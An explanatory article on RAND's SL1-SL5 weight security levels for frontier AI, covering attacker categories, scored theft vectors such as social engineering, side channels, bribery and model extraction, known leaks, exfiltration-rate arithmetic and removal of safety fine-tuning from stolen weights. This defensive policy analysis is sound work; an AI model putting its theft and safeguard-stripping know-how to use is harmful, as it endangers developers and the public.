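# Weight security levels for frontier AI: the RAND ladder and its use in safety frameworks

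## Model weights, and rating their protection separately from the model

A weight security level is a grade for how well an AI developer protects a model against theft. The best-known grades are the five, SL1 to SL5, that RAND, a US nonprofit research organization, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND defines each level by the strongest kind of attacker that the protection will probably stop, from amateurs at SL1 to the best-resourced states at SL5. Some developers now use these grades, or rules much like them, to state how carefully they will guard their most capable models.

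The developer is guarding the model's weights. A large language model consists of a fixed structure, called the architecture, and a very long list of numbers, called the weights. The weights start out arbitrary. During training, a program runs text through the model, measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly, repeating this an enormous number of times. The trained model's abilities come from the final values of the weights. Producing them takes great effort, but they are stored on the developer's computers as an ordinary file, or often a set of files, that someone could copy.

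### What a stolen copy gives away

Most people who use a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models at the time of its development, never have access to its weights. They send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), and the developer's computers run the model and return the answer. This lets the developer screen requests and answers with separate filters, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts, and fix a weakness for all users at once. These safeguards are not part of the weights, so after an exfiltration, which is the copying of weights out of the developer's systems without authorization, the thief can run the model on other computers without the safeguards.

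Some safeguards are copied along with the weights. Developers fine-tune their models, continuing the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, so that the models decline dangerous requests. But fine-tuning only adjusts the weights, and whoever holds the weights can adjust them again. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) makes the strong claim that attackers with the weights can cheaply unlock "any and all underlying capabilities" of a system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) broadly agree, describing in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* how malicious users of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, can undo the safety training or delete the code that blocks harmful uses.

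The word "underlying" matters in that claim, though, because retraining mostly brings out what a model has already learned. If the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, there is less to bring out. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that such filtering resists hostile fine-tuning ten times as effectively as defenses added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. They also note OpenAI's finding that hostile fine-tuning did not bring its open-weight gpt-oss models to its high capability thresholds. Developers take these precautions for models they mean to release. A company that expects to keep its weights private has less reason to take them, so a stolen closed model may well be easier to adapt for harmful use than a published one.

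Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. RAND gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates the computing cost of using a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words; about four tokens make three words). At that rate, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief also needs to know the architecture, but RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper that argues for government approval of frontier models, equates holding the weights with having trained the model oneself. That is about right for anyone who only wants to use or modify the model, but a bit too strong in general, since the thief doesn't gain the know-how to build the next one.

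The developer also cannot take back a stolen copy of the weights, whereas it can cancel a leaked API key. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025), an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, posted a private API key online that opened at least 60 private and fine-tuned models. The key still worked nearly two months after a security firm first alerted the employee. But xAI could end the access by canceling the key, because anyone using it was sending requests to xAI's computers. Bengio and colleagues note that even when developers publish weights on purpose, removing the file from hosting sites puts off only casual users, since determined ones find a copy that somebody has stored or reposted. If a thief keeps the weights private, there is no public file to remove.

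The advantage gained by stealing a model's weights fades over time. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, someone who steals a leading model has about a year before everyone else can download an equally capable one for free. Much of the benefit of weight security is therefore that it delays access to a model's capabilities, at least while other developers keep publishing weights at that pace.

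### Why RAND singled out the weights

An AI company has many other things worth stealing, including source code, training data and research know-how. RAND acknowledges that these matter but leaves them aside for two reasons.

One reason to protect model weights is that a single theft gives an attacker the result of everything the developer spent on computing power, data and accumulated improvements in training methods. An attacker would need all three to reproduce a frontier model without stealing it.

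The other, practical reason is that RAND thinks weights are easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data. An architecture is a small amount of information that an engineer can memorize, and many of her colleagues need to know it too. Training data often come from the public web or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had sole control of them. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so an unauthorized copy requires a large transfer that monitoring might catch. And although the company uses the weights constantly, hardly anyone needs to read them in full. The developer can keep them in a few places and have staff and servers use them through what RAND calls copy-resistant interfaces, which accept requests and return answers without handing over the file.

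How much the weights' size hinders theft depends on how they are taken. A terabyte is a lot to send across a monitored network, but an ordinary portable drive holds several. RAND also concedes that customers expect the model to be online at all times, which limits how thoroughly a commercial developer can isolate it. Weights are a better place to focus defenses than the architecture or the data, but that doesn't make them easy to defend.

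### Known leaks and thefts

RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak involving one of the most capable models of its time. It cites LLaMA, a Meta language model whose weights appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Meta had shared LLaMA's weights with approved researchers, and a copy leaked from there. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in at the developer.

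This helps reconcile RAND's count with a statement by Bengio and colleagues that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented instance of model weight theft. They treat theft and leakage as separate routes, and their statement covers only theft. The absence of documented thefts is also weak evidence of good security, because a victim could fail to notice a theft or keep it private. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

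The incident closest to a confirmed theft since then happened at Fireworks AI, a hosting company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. On October 6, 2026, the company discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without authorization. Its first notice reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets, but it revised that account on November 9. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of customers. *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), describes, more specifically, unauthorized access to incomplete model weights.

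Calling this the first theft of a frontier model would be a stretch, because none of these accounts identifies the owners of the incomplete models or describes a finished model leaving a frontier developer's own systems. The attackers may not have been after the weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that investigators traced the attack to a financially motivated criminal group, and that Fireworks saw it as part of a wider wave in which criminals hijack and resell access to language models. Some of the weights Fireworks hosts were already public, including those of the open-weight models that the software company Notion used it to serve.

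Still, the incident fits an older worry about hosting firms. In 2024 researchers from the security company Wiz described breaking into three of them, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) explains that they uploaded malicious models, escaped from the software containers that separate one customer from another, and reached other customers' confidential models and data. They reported the flaws to the companies, which fixed them. A developer's defenses do little to protect its weights if a supplier with weaker defenses also holds a copy.

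Two other incidents from 2026 could be mistaken for weight thefts. In March a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, but not model weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes what the drafts revealed about an unreleased model. In July an intruder got into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to internal datasets and credentials, with no evidence of tampering with public models.

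### Two scales and a rule that joins them

RAND's ladder does not specify which models deserve this protection, or how much. RAND excludes models whose weights don't need to be kept secret, calls the assessment of large-scale risk from models "a nascent field," and suggests that future security measures might depend on each model's risk, which others would have to assess.

Developers publish policies, called frontier safety frameworks, that set out which capabilities of a model call for which safeguards. Anthropic issued one in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December; Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into legal requirements. The frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer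 must add safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. An early version of Anthropic's policy, which *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* quotes, set the condition that for a tier of models called ASL-3, non-state attackers should be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and states should be unable to steal them without significant expense.

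That condition contains two measurements. Hazard is what the model could do in the wrong hands, and protection is which attackers would probably fail to get it. A developer can measure hazard by testing the model, and the result would be the same if the weights sat on an unlocked laptop. Protection depends on networks, buildings and staff, all of which a team of hired intruders could probe without knowing what the model does. A rule called the mapping connects the two by assigning a required security level to each capability threshold. The mapping rests on a judgment about who would want the model and how much risk of theft is tolerable, so no test of the model or the building can supply it.

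Biologists have long rated the danger of a microbe separately from the protection around it. A risk group, from 1 to 4, rates a microbe by how serious a disease it causes in people and whether prevention or treatment exists. A biosafety level, also from 1 to 4, rates the laboratory and its working practices. The two numbers often match, but choosing a biosafety level also requires an assessment of the planned work. American guidelines place HIV in Risk Group 3, yet laboratories routinely handle patients' blood samples at Biosafety Level 2 and use Level 3 to produce concentrated virus. The parallel with weight security is imperfect, because biosafety levels are mostly meant to prevent accidents, while weight security is meant to prevent theft.

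Suppose a developer has two models. One can walk a novice through making a dangerous pathogen but is mediocre at everything else. The other knows little biology but finds and exploits software flaws as well as a professional does. The developer's framework requires SL3 for both, the level RAND defines as protection against cybercrime syndicates and insider threats. The developer fears that an insider will sell a copy of the first model to someone who wants to cause mass casualties, and that a criminal gang will steal the second and use it every day for extortion. An outsider who learns only that both models require SL3 can tell which kinds of thieves the developer means to stop, but not what they would gain by stealing either model.

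The two ratings can also change independently. If new tests show that the first model is more dangerous than the developer thought, its weights need more protection, but their existing protection is unchanged. Better security also doesn't make the model less harmful if its weights get out. A developer's target level, the one it aims for, can also differ from its achieved level, the one its systems actually reach. A critic who says that a company's security is inadequate could therefore mean that the company underrated the model's danger, that SL3 is too low for that kind of model, or that the company promised SL3 and never reached it. Capability tests help assess the first complaint, and an inspection of the company's systems helps assess the third. The second depends on judgments about attackers and how much risk of theft is acceptable.

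## How attackers are graded: the five operational capacity categories

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and expertise behind an attempted theft. Each security level corresponds to the category with the same number, so SL3 protection will probably stop an OC3 operation.

| Category and title | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
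|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2: Professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, but no access |
| OC3: Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals; or an insider with much less expertise and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or, for the insider, significant access |
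| OC4: Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in fields such as hacking, espionage and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State resources, plus infrastructure and access developed over decades |

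These figures are rough upper limits. An OC2 operation, for instance, is comparable to or weaker than one run by a capable individual with several weeks and $10,000. Each category also includes everything the categories below it can do. A state running an OC4 operation can send the same deceptive emails as an amateur, and has no reason to avoid them if they would work.

The budget covers only the particular operation, so attackers in the upper categories are stronger than their budgets alone would make them. An OC4 operation has $100,000 for each of its 100 people, most of which would probably go on a year's pay. Its strength comes largely from what its sponsor already has. This is why RAND is wary of judging a defense by the price of beating it. A way of breaking into computers through the Chrome browser might cost an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one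 can reuse it for much less.

RAND grades operations rather than the organizations behind them. A capable hacker group's untargeted or low-priority attacks count as OC2, even if its most serious work counts as OC3. RAND estimates that each of the top states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it reserves OC5 for the handful of operations those states care about most. The OC4 estimate seems plausible given press reports, cited by RAND, that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, though some of those may have been smaller than OC4.

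The titles in the table are examples of who might fall into each category. If a title and its definition conflict, the definition applies. For example, investigators traced the Fireworks AI breach to a financially motivated criminal group, but that alone doesn't make it an OC3 operation. If the group turned out to be one competent person with a few weeks and a few thousand dollars, the breach would be OC2.

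Later work has kept these definitions, although attackers may now be able to do more with the same budget by using AI. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting the know-how behind AI models, reprints them unchanged. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attackers it is meant to stop in nearly the same words RAND used for OC5.

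### Thirty-eight ways to get closer to the weights

The definitions describe an attacker's resources, but a defender also needs to know what the attacker could do with them. To find out, RAND read published accounts of attacks and interviewed 32 experts:

- 8 senior information security staff at frontier AI companies
- 6 other senior staff at those companies
- 6 government national security officials who specialize in information security
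- 6 prominent experts from the information security industry
- 4 independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organizations
- 2 specialists in insider threats

More than half of them had therefore worked at frontier AI developers and probably knew the systems well. Only six worked in government national security, where people are most likely to have seen state operations from the inside.

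RAND compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, which are distinct methods that help an attacker reach or copy the weights. To include a method, RAND generally required evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real digital system. It made exceptions for several new AI-specific attacks, because most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to work, and for a few advanced methods that states use, because several experts testified to real cases that had never become public.

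The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. RAND estimated how feasible each vector was for attackers at each OC level, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The table below gives one example from each category.

| RAND's category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
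| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Intentional backdoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bypassing the primary security system (3) | Additional, less secure copies of data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
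| Unauthorized physical access (7) | Malicious placement of portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Services and equipment the organization uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker and the wider security community have not yet found or fixed. Social engineering means tricking people into giving up access. Model extraction means working out a model's weights from its outputs, without access to the weight file.

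A side-channel attack exploits a physical effect of a computation, such as heat, noise or timing. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND report's first author, gives the example of RSA, a well-known encryption method. RSA multiplies some numbers and squares others, and the two operations use different amounts of electricity. Someone who tracks the power use can tell which operation is running and use that to break the encryption within minutes.

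A supply chain attack reaches its target through something the target buys or uses. Nevo describes the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers hid a backdoor (a secret way in) in SolarWinds' software updates. Some 18,000 organizations installed the updates, and the attackers picked more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. They had undetected access for about 14 months.

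Attackers without state backing can use some of the methods. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it plugs into, which helps explain why even amateurs score 2 for planting portable devices.

### What a score assumes

A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. These are estimates for a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 defenses, the basic protections that any company can easily get. For an attack that consists of defeating a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the company has that defense.

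RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The 5 for social engineering at OC3 therefore means that a criminal gang has a better than 80 percent chance of making progress toward the weights by tricking the staff of a poorly defended company, not that it has the same chance of stealing them. A frontier developer with better defenses should do better than the scores imply.

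The estimates also account for the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the costs and risks. This may be why an armed break-in scores only 2 at OC4, since many states could storm an office building but few would do so in another country to steal model weights.

RAND is not quite consistent about whose chances it is estimating. A note under the table of scores refers to an arbitrary actor from the category, while the longer explanation refers to whichever actor in the category is best at the attack in question. The longer explanation is probably the better guide, because RAND gave it to the experts during the scoring.

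The scores help determine which defenses belong at which security level. RAND puts a measure against a particular attack into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. It counts eight vectors as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a developer that only wants to stop the weaker attackers can leave out the measures specific to those eight. Going by the scores themselves, eight vectors first rise above 1 at OC4:

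- intentional backdoors in the access control system
- model extraction
- side-channel attacks
- evading physical access controls
- penetrating physical hardware security
- armed break-ins
- candidate placement, or getting an agent hired
- what RAND calls organizational leverage attacks

A ninth, military takeover, scores above 1 only at OC5. Calling some of these attacks "feasible" overstates their chances, since an attack that scores 2 would still usually fail.

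### What happens when many attackers try

"Likely infeasible" also understates the risk at a score of 1, because a chance of up to 20 percent is substantial if many attackers try. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts, but doesn't give a figure. Suppose, hypothetically, that an operation has a 5 percent chance of success and that 20 groups each attempt it independently. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 percent.

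This calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose the chance is 5 percent because one company in 20 has the flaw that the attack exploits, and the attack always works if the flaw is there. Twenty groups that try it on the same company will then either all succeed or all fail, and the chance that at least one succeeds is still 5 percent. Real attempts probably fall between these two cases. Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, which would make later ones more likely to succeed, while defenders can learn from them too, which would make later ones less likely to succeed. A developer that expects many attackers should still worry about attacks that score 1, but it can't calculate its risk from the scores alone.

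Nevo makes a similar calculation about insiders in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. In his example, 50 employees can read the full weights, and their chief executive is 98 percent confident in each of them. The chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so a leak is more likely than not. Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 people well enough to be even that confident. The 2 percent risk per person is an assumption, but the example shows why giving fewer people access can help more than vetting them a little better. Halving the group to 25 would raise the chance of no leak to about 60 percent. Achieving that with all 50 would require about 99 percent confidence in each, which means halving the estimated risk per person.

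### How much weight the scores can bear

The scores are less precise than they look. RAND asked the experts for estimates, showed them the tentative results, collected objections, and then held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or opinions in words. RAND therefore describes each score as a rough "center of mass" of expert opinion and not a mathematical average, so readers can't calculate a margin of error from it.

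RAND also disregarded opinions that the evidence directly contradicted. For example, if several criminal groups had already carried out an attack, it set aside claims that such groups couldn't. This is sensible, but it may push the scores up slightly, because a single documented attack can refute a claim that an attack is impossible, while evidence that a secretive state lacks some ability is hard to find.

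The experts mostly agreed about conventional digital attacks, such as exploiting software flaws and stolen credentials. They broadly agreed that insiders are a major source of risk and that developers should put significant effort into reducing it. Their opinions varied much more on physical break-ins, supply chains, human intelligence, and unusual ways of reaching data or networks. Most agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific attacks was highly uncertain.

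The experts disagreed especially sharply about side-channel attacks and direct access to zero-days at scale. Nevo's account of zero-days suggests why outsiders would struggle to judge that access. He says China requires researchers and organizations with any presence in the country to report software flaws to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. Attackers at OC4 or OC5 might also break into the channels people use to report flaws to software makers, which would give them a steady supply of new ones. If he is right, a state could have dozens or hundreds of zero-days, but he doesn't know how many, and few people outside such a program could know.

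Across all the vectors, views converged much more for OC1 to OC3 than for OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least certain for the attackers that the two highest security levels are supposed to stop. RAND thinks it prudent to allow that these scores may be too low. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, so a count of publicly known attacks would miss most of them. But this secrecy could hide an overestimate as easily as an underestimate, and it means readers have to take much of the case for the OC4 and OC5 scores on trust.

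The scores in RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights are not directly comparable with those in the 2024 report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 participants to judge, yes or no, whether each attack was feasible, then combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A 5 in the 2026 report seems to reflect how many experts said yes, while a 5 in the 2024 report is an estimated chance of success above 80 percent. An attack that every participant thought was only just feasible could get a top score in 2026 and a much lower one under the 2024 method.

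### Insiders and criminal gangs in one category

A single scale works best if stronger attackers can do everything that weaker ones can, and more. OC3 is an awkward fit because it includes two kinds of attacker, neither of them simply stronger than the other. One is a group of ten professionals with $1 million and no access to the company. The other is an insider, such as a senior researcher, with little money or hacking skill but a legitimate login to sensitive systems. A developer that watches its staff closely but is slow to fix its software may be fairly safe from the insider and vulnerable to the professionals, and another developer could have the opposite problem.

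RAND accepts that OC3 is more diverse than the other categories. It groups these attackers together because it judges that robust defense against each requires a comparable investment, even though the necessary measures only partly overlap. Its SL3 list includes every measure needed against any of them, so grouping them matters less: a developer that fully implements the list should be protected against both the gang and the researcher.

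Another point in RAND's favor is that a gang can recruit an insider. Bribery scores 4 at OC3 but only 1 at OC2, so RAND thinks serious criminals have a good chance of buying help from someone inside a company. A defense against outsiders alone wouldn't be much use against a gang that is paying a researcher.

The grouping works less well for a developer that is partway between two levels. A company that could stop most criminal gangs but not a dishonest engineer hasn't reached SL3, so it can claim SL2 at most. But RAND's threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. An outsider who hears only that the company is at SL2 can't tell that it is well protected against gangs, or that its remaining weakness is its own staff.

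Differences between states are also hard to fit on the scale. Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state is trying to copy the weights in secret. RAND warns that developers will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have used state power against domestic targets. A government that can send police to the data center doesn't need a larger budget or more skilled hackers than a foreign rival, so the OC categories don't capture its advantage.

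RAND suggests that readers choose the category that best fits the attacker they expect, then adjust their defenses wherever that attacker differs from the category's scores. For example, a developer worried mainly about industrial espionage could start from OC3 and add precautions against a competitor's agent applying for a job. RAND scores that attack at 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4. The resulting defenses would suit the developer better than the standard SL3 list, but a single security level would no longer fully describe them.

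## What each security level requires, from SL1 to SL5

Each of RAND's security levels has two parts. One is a goal, which names the attackers that a system at that level should stop. The other is a benchmark system, a list of concrete measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for meeting the goal. The goals are short:

| Level | Claim about the system | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart" | Amateur attempts (OC1) |
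| SL2 | "can likely thwart most" | Professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart" | Cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most" | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" | The highest-priority attacks of the most capable states (OC5) |

The claim is much weaker at SL5, where "could plausibly be claimed" replaces "likely." "Likely" means that the defense should usually work, while the SL5 wording means only that a reasonable person could argue that it does. RAND also describes SL5 more loosely as a system "protected from" these operations, but the longer definition is more reliable.

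The SL4 definition requires a developer to stop only "most" OC4 operations. If a state ran 100 of them against one developer, the developer could stop 95, meet the definition, and still lose its weights to the other five. The SL1 and SL3 definitions omit "most", though this is probably loose drafting and not a stricter requirement.

### How a measure gets its level

The feasibility scores determine the level at which many measures first appear, since a measure against a particular attack belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. Bribery, for example, scores 1 at OC2 and 4 at OC3, so a program to detect disloyal employees first appears at SL3. Side-channel attacks first score above 1 at OC4, so simple precautions against them, such as keeping servers out of sight of windows and away from thin shared walls, start at SL4.

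This rule can't assign every measure to a level, because a team that responds to break-ins helps against almost any attack, and some measures only work if others are already in place. RAND settled these cases by consulting its experts repeatedly, without a formula. The experts also wanted defense in depth, or several layers of protection, so that the weights are still safe if one layer fails.

The requirements do not always follow the rule. At SL3 the developer must limit how many requests per second one account can make, partly to slow down model extraction, in which an attacker tries to work out the weights from the model's answers. But RAND scores model extraction at only 1 for OC3, so applying the rule strictly would put the limit at SL4. Including it at SL3 does little harm, since it is cheap and also helps against other kinds of abuse.

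Each level includes all the measures from the levels below. Some requirements simply get stricter along the way:

| Requirement | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | May be one person | Qualified people on call at all hours | At least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people or more | Adds a dedicated team searching for zero-days |
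| Deadline for security updates | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | 7 days for personal devices, 21 for production systems | 2 days and 7 days for critical updates | As SL3 | As SL3 |
| Independent security layers | None specified | None specified | 2 | 4 | 8 |

An independent layer is one that should keep the weights safe even if every other layer has failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if they defeat any one, the developer must treat the whole system as having failed. Higher security levels require more independent layers because the strongest attackers probably have several zero-days at once.

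### Five environments

A developer usually needs its weights in several places, and RAND considered five environments in which it would have to protect them:

- model training
- research on trained large models, such as fine-tuning
- internal deployment, where the developer's own staff use the model
- public API deployment, where customers send requests and may also fine-tune the model
- on-premises deployment, where another organization runs the model itself

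A thief needs only one copy, so strong protection in four environments doesn't make up for weak protection in the fifth. Protecting all five is difficult because people need different things from the weights in each. Customers can get their questions answered without direct access to the weights, but a researcher may want to run untested code on them, and training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly.

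On-premises deployment is especially hard to reconcile with these requirements because it puts the model on a third party's computers, and SL3 bars third-party services from having access to the weights. RAND's solution at SL5 is a sealed device that would let the customer run the model without being able to read its weights, but as of 2024 RAND knew of nobody who had built one.

### SL1 and SL2: ordinary good practice

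A company can buy most of what SL1 requires. The developer keeps the weights mainly in a commercial cloud provider's data centers, encrypts them as best it can, and logs who opens them. Staff with sensitive access need a second proof of identity besides a password. The developer trusts staff to keep sensitive files on company devices. RAND advises companies at this stage against writing their own security software, because they are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix known ones. RAND considers SL1 insufficient against "all but the most trivial attackers."

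At SL2 the developer applies well-known good security practices everywhere, since an attacker looking for an easy target will exploit anything the developer has missed. The weights stay on servers and off laptops. Anyone working with them must log in with a physical security key and use it again after a minute or so. The developer keeps a record of these actions that nobody can edit, and searches its network for stray copies of the weights. It also sends its staff fake phishing emails and hires an outside firm to try to break in.

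These measures do little to stop a dishonest employee. Everyone on the relevant development team can still have access, and a person with a legitimate login and security key passes most of the checks. Logging might help the developer identify who took the weights, but by then the developer couldn't get them back.

RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about details at SL3 and much more deeply about SL4 and SL5.

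### SL3: fewer people, with less access

At SL3, the developer assumes that attackers have access or abilities it didn't expect. They may work for the company, have a zero-day, or have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. The developer therefore tries to leave them as little to attack as possible.

The biggest change is that even authorized staff can no longer read the weights directly and copy them wherever they like. RAND suggests three ways for them to keep working.

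One way to protect the weights is to let people use them only through functions the security team has checked. A customer sends text and gets text back. A researcher who is fine-tuning the model can send data forward through it and corrections backward, without seeing the weights. The checking has to be thorough, because someone could collect all the weights by repeatedly calling a harmless-looking function that returns just one.

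The developer can also let researchers run any code but limit how much data can leave the machine, for example to less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. Or it can give them complete freedom on a computer with no outside connections, in a room where no electronic device may enter or leave. This last option relies on people being unable to memorize or write down more than a tiny part of the weights.

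RAND would allow up to 100 people to run code with limited output, 50 to work in the isolated room, and 20 to make copies. Each full copy also needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. The 50 in the isolated room have no easy way to take the weights out. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo gives an example of a likely leak among 50 trusted employees, but those employees can read the full weights. Some of RAND's experts still thought that the weights couldn't be secure unless the developer cut the number of people with access to roughly the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

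SL3 also requires multiparty authorization, which means at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. To enforce this, the developer has to remove features that let an engineer force a change through alone.

The insider threat program includes background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Staff learn to recognize and report suspicious behavior. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, in which people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases. This is a good reason to encourage reporting, but most cases had no such warning, so the developer also needs the technical limits.

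Outside testers also become more important at SL3. The developer pays an elite team to attack its systems, shows the team the design and code, and gives it employee credentials so it can act as an insider.

These requirements slow research. Many existing tools for debugging models or studying how they work internally need full access to the weights, so they don't meet any of the three options. A developer would have to rewrite them or stop using them.

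### SL4: limits built into hardware

At SL4 the developer moves its most important protections into hardware, because an attacker with many zero-days can probably defeat any protection that depends on software alone. It keeps the weights in what RAND calls protected setups, which can range from one server to a whole data center. These are physically separate from other systems and have only a few, carefully defined connections to the outside. The connections run through special-purpose hardware that can pass along a request to the model but can't run arbitrary code. Staff remove spare ports or glue them shut, and nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the machines.

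The developer should also use confidential computing once it is available. Computers normally have to decrypt data before working with it, and an attacker who controls the computer can read the data then. Confidential computing does this work inside a protected part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment. The key that decrypts the weights never leaves this environment, which runs only approved code and outputs only the model's answers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a valuable next step. But in mid-2024 the technology wasn't yet ready for regular use on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, and the versions available then didn't protect against physical tampering with the chip.

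SL4 also changes how the company is run. The security team can veto product decisions, and at least ten of its members need hands-on experience with state-level operations. The company vets its investors, in case one of them uses its influence to weaken security. To check that the isolation works, it also runs software that keeps trying to copy itself out of the protected setup.

### How long it takes to copy the weights out

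The protected setup still has to send answers to users, and an attacker who gets inside could try to send the weights out the same way. At SL4 the developer therefore uses hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth, to restrict how fast data can leave.

The time needed to copy the weights out is their size divided by the speed of the connection. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, the transfer takes about 23 days at 1 megabyte per second and about 6 years at 10 kilobytes per second. RAND suggests limiting transfers at SL4 to perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year, although it says more research is needed to set the number. For this model, the limit would be 100 gigabytes per year, or about 3 kilobytes per second, and a full copy would take 20 years.

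A thief may not need a full copy, though. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but RAND notes that models still work decently with 4 bits per weight, which would cut the transfer to a quarter of its size. Many large models are also divided into parts that handle different inputs, and RAND thinks that stealing, say, 25 percent of such a model's weights might be enough to get dangerous capabilities. If both shortcuts worked, the thief would need to transfer only 125 gigabytes rather than 2 terabytes. This would take less than five months instead of six years at 10 kilobytes per second, and 15 months instead of 20 years at the SL4 limit.

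RAND advises developers setting output limits at SL3 to assume that the weights' effective size is at most a tenth of their actual size. The same reasoning applies at SL4. With an effective size of 200 gigabytes, a 5 percent limit would allow 10 gigabytes of output per year. Stealing 125 gigabytes would then take more than 12 years, by which time the model would almost certainly be obsolete.

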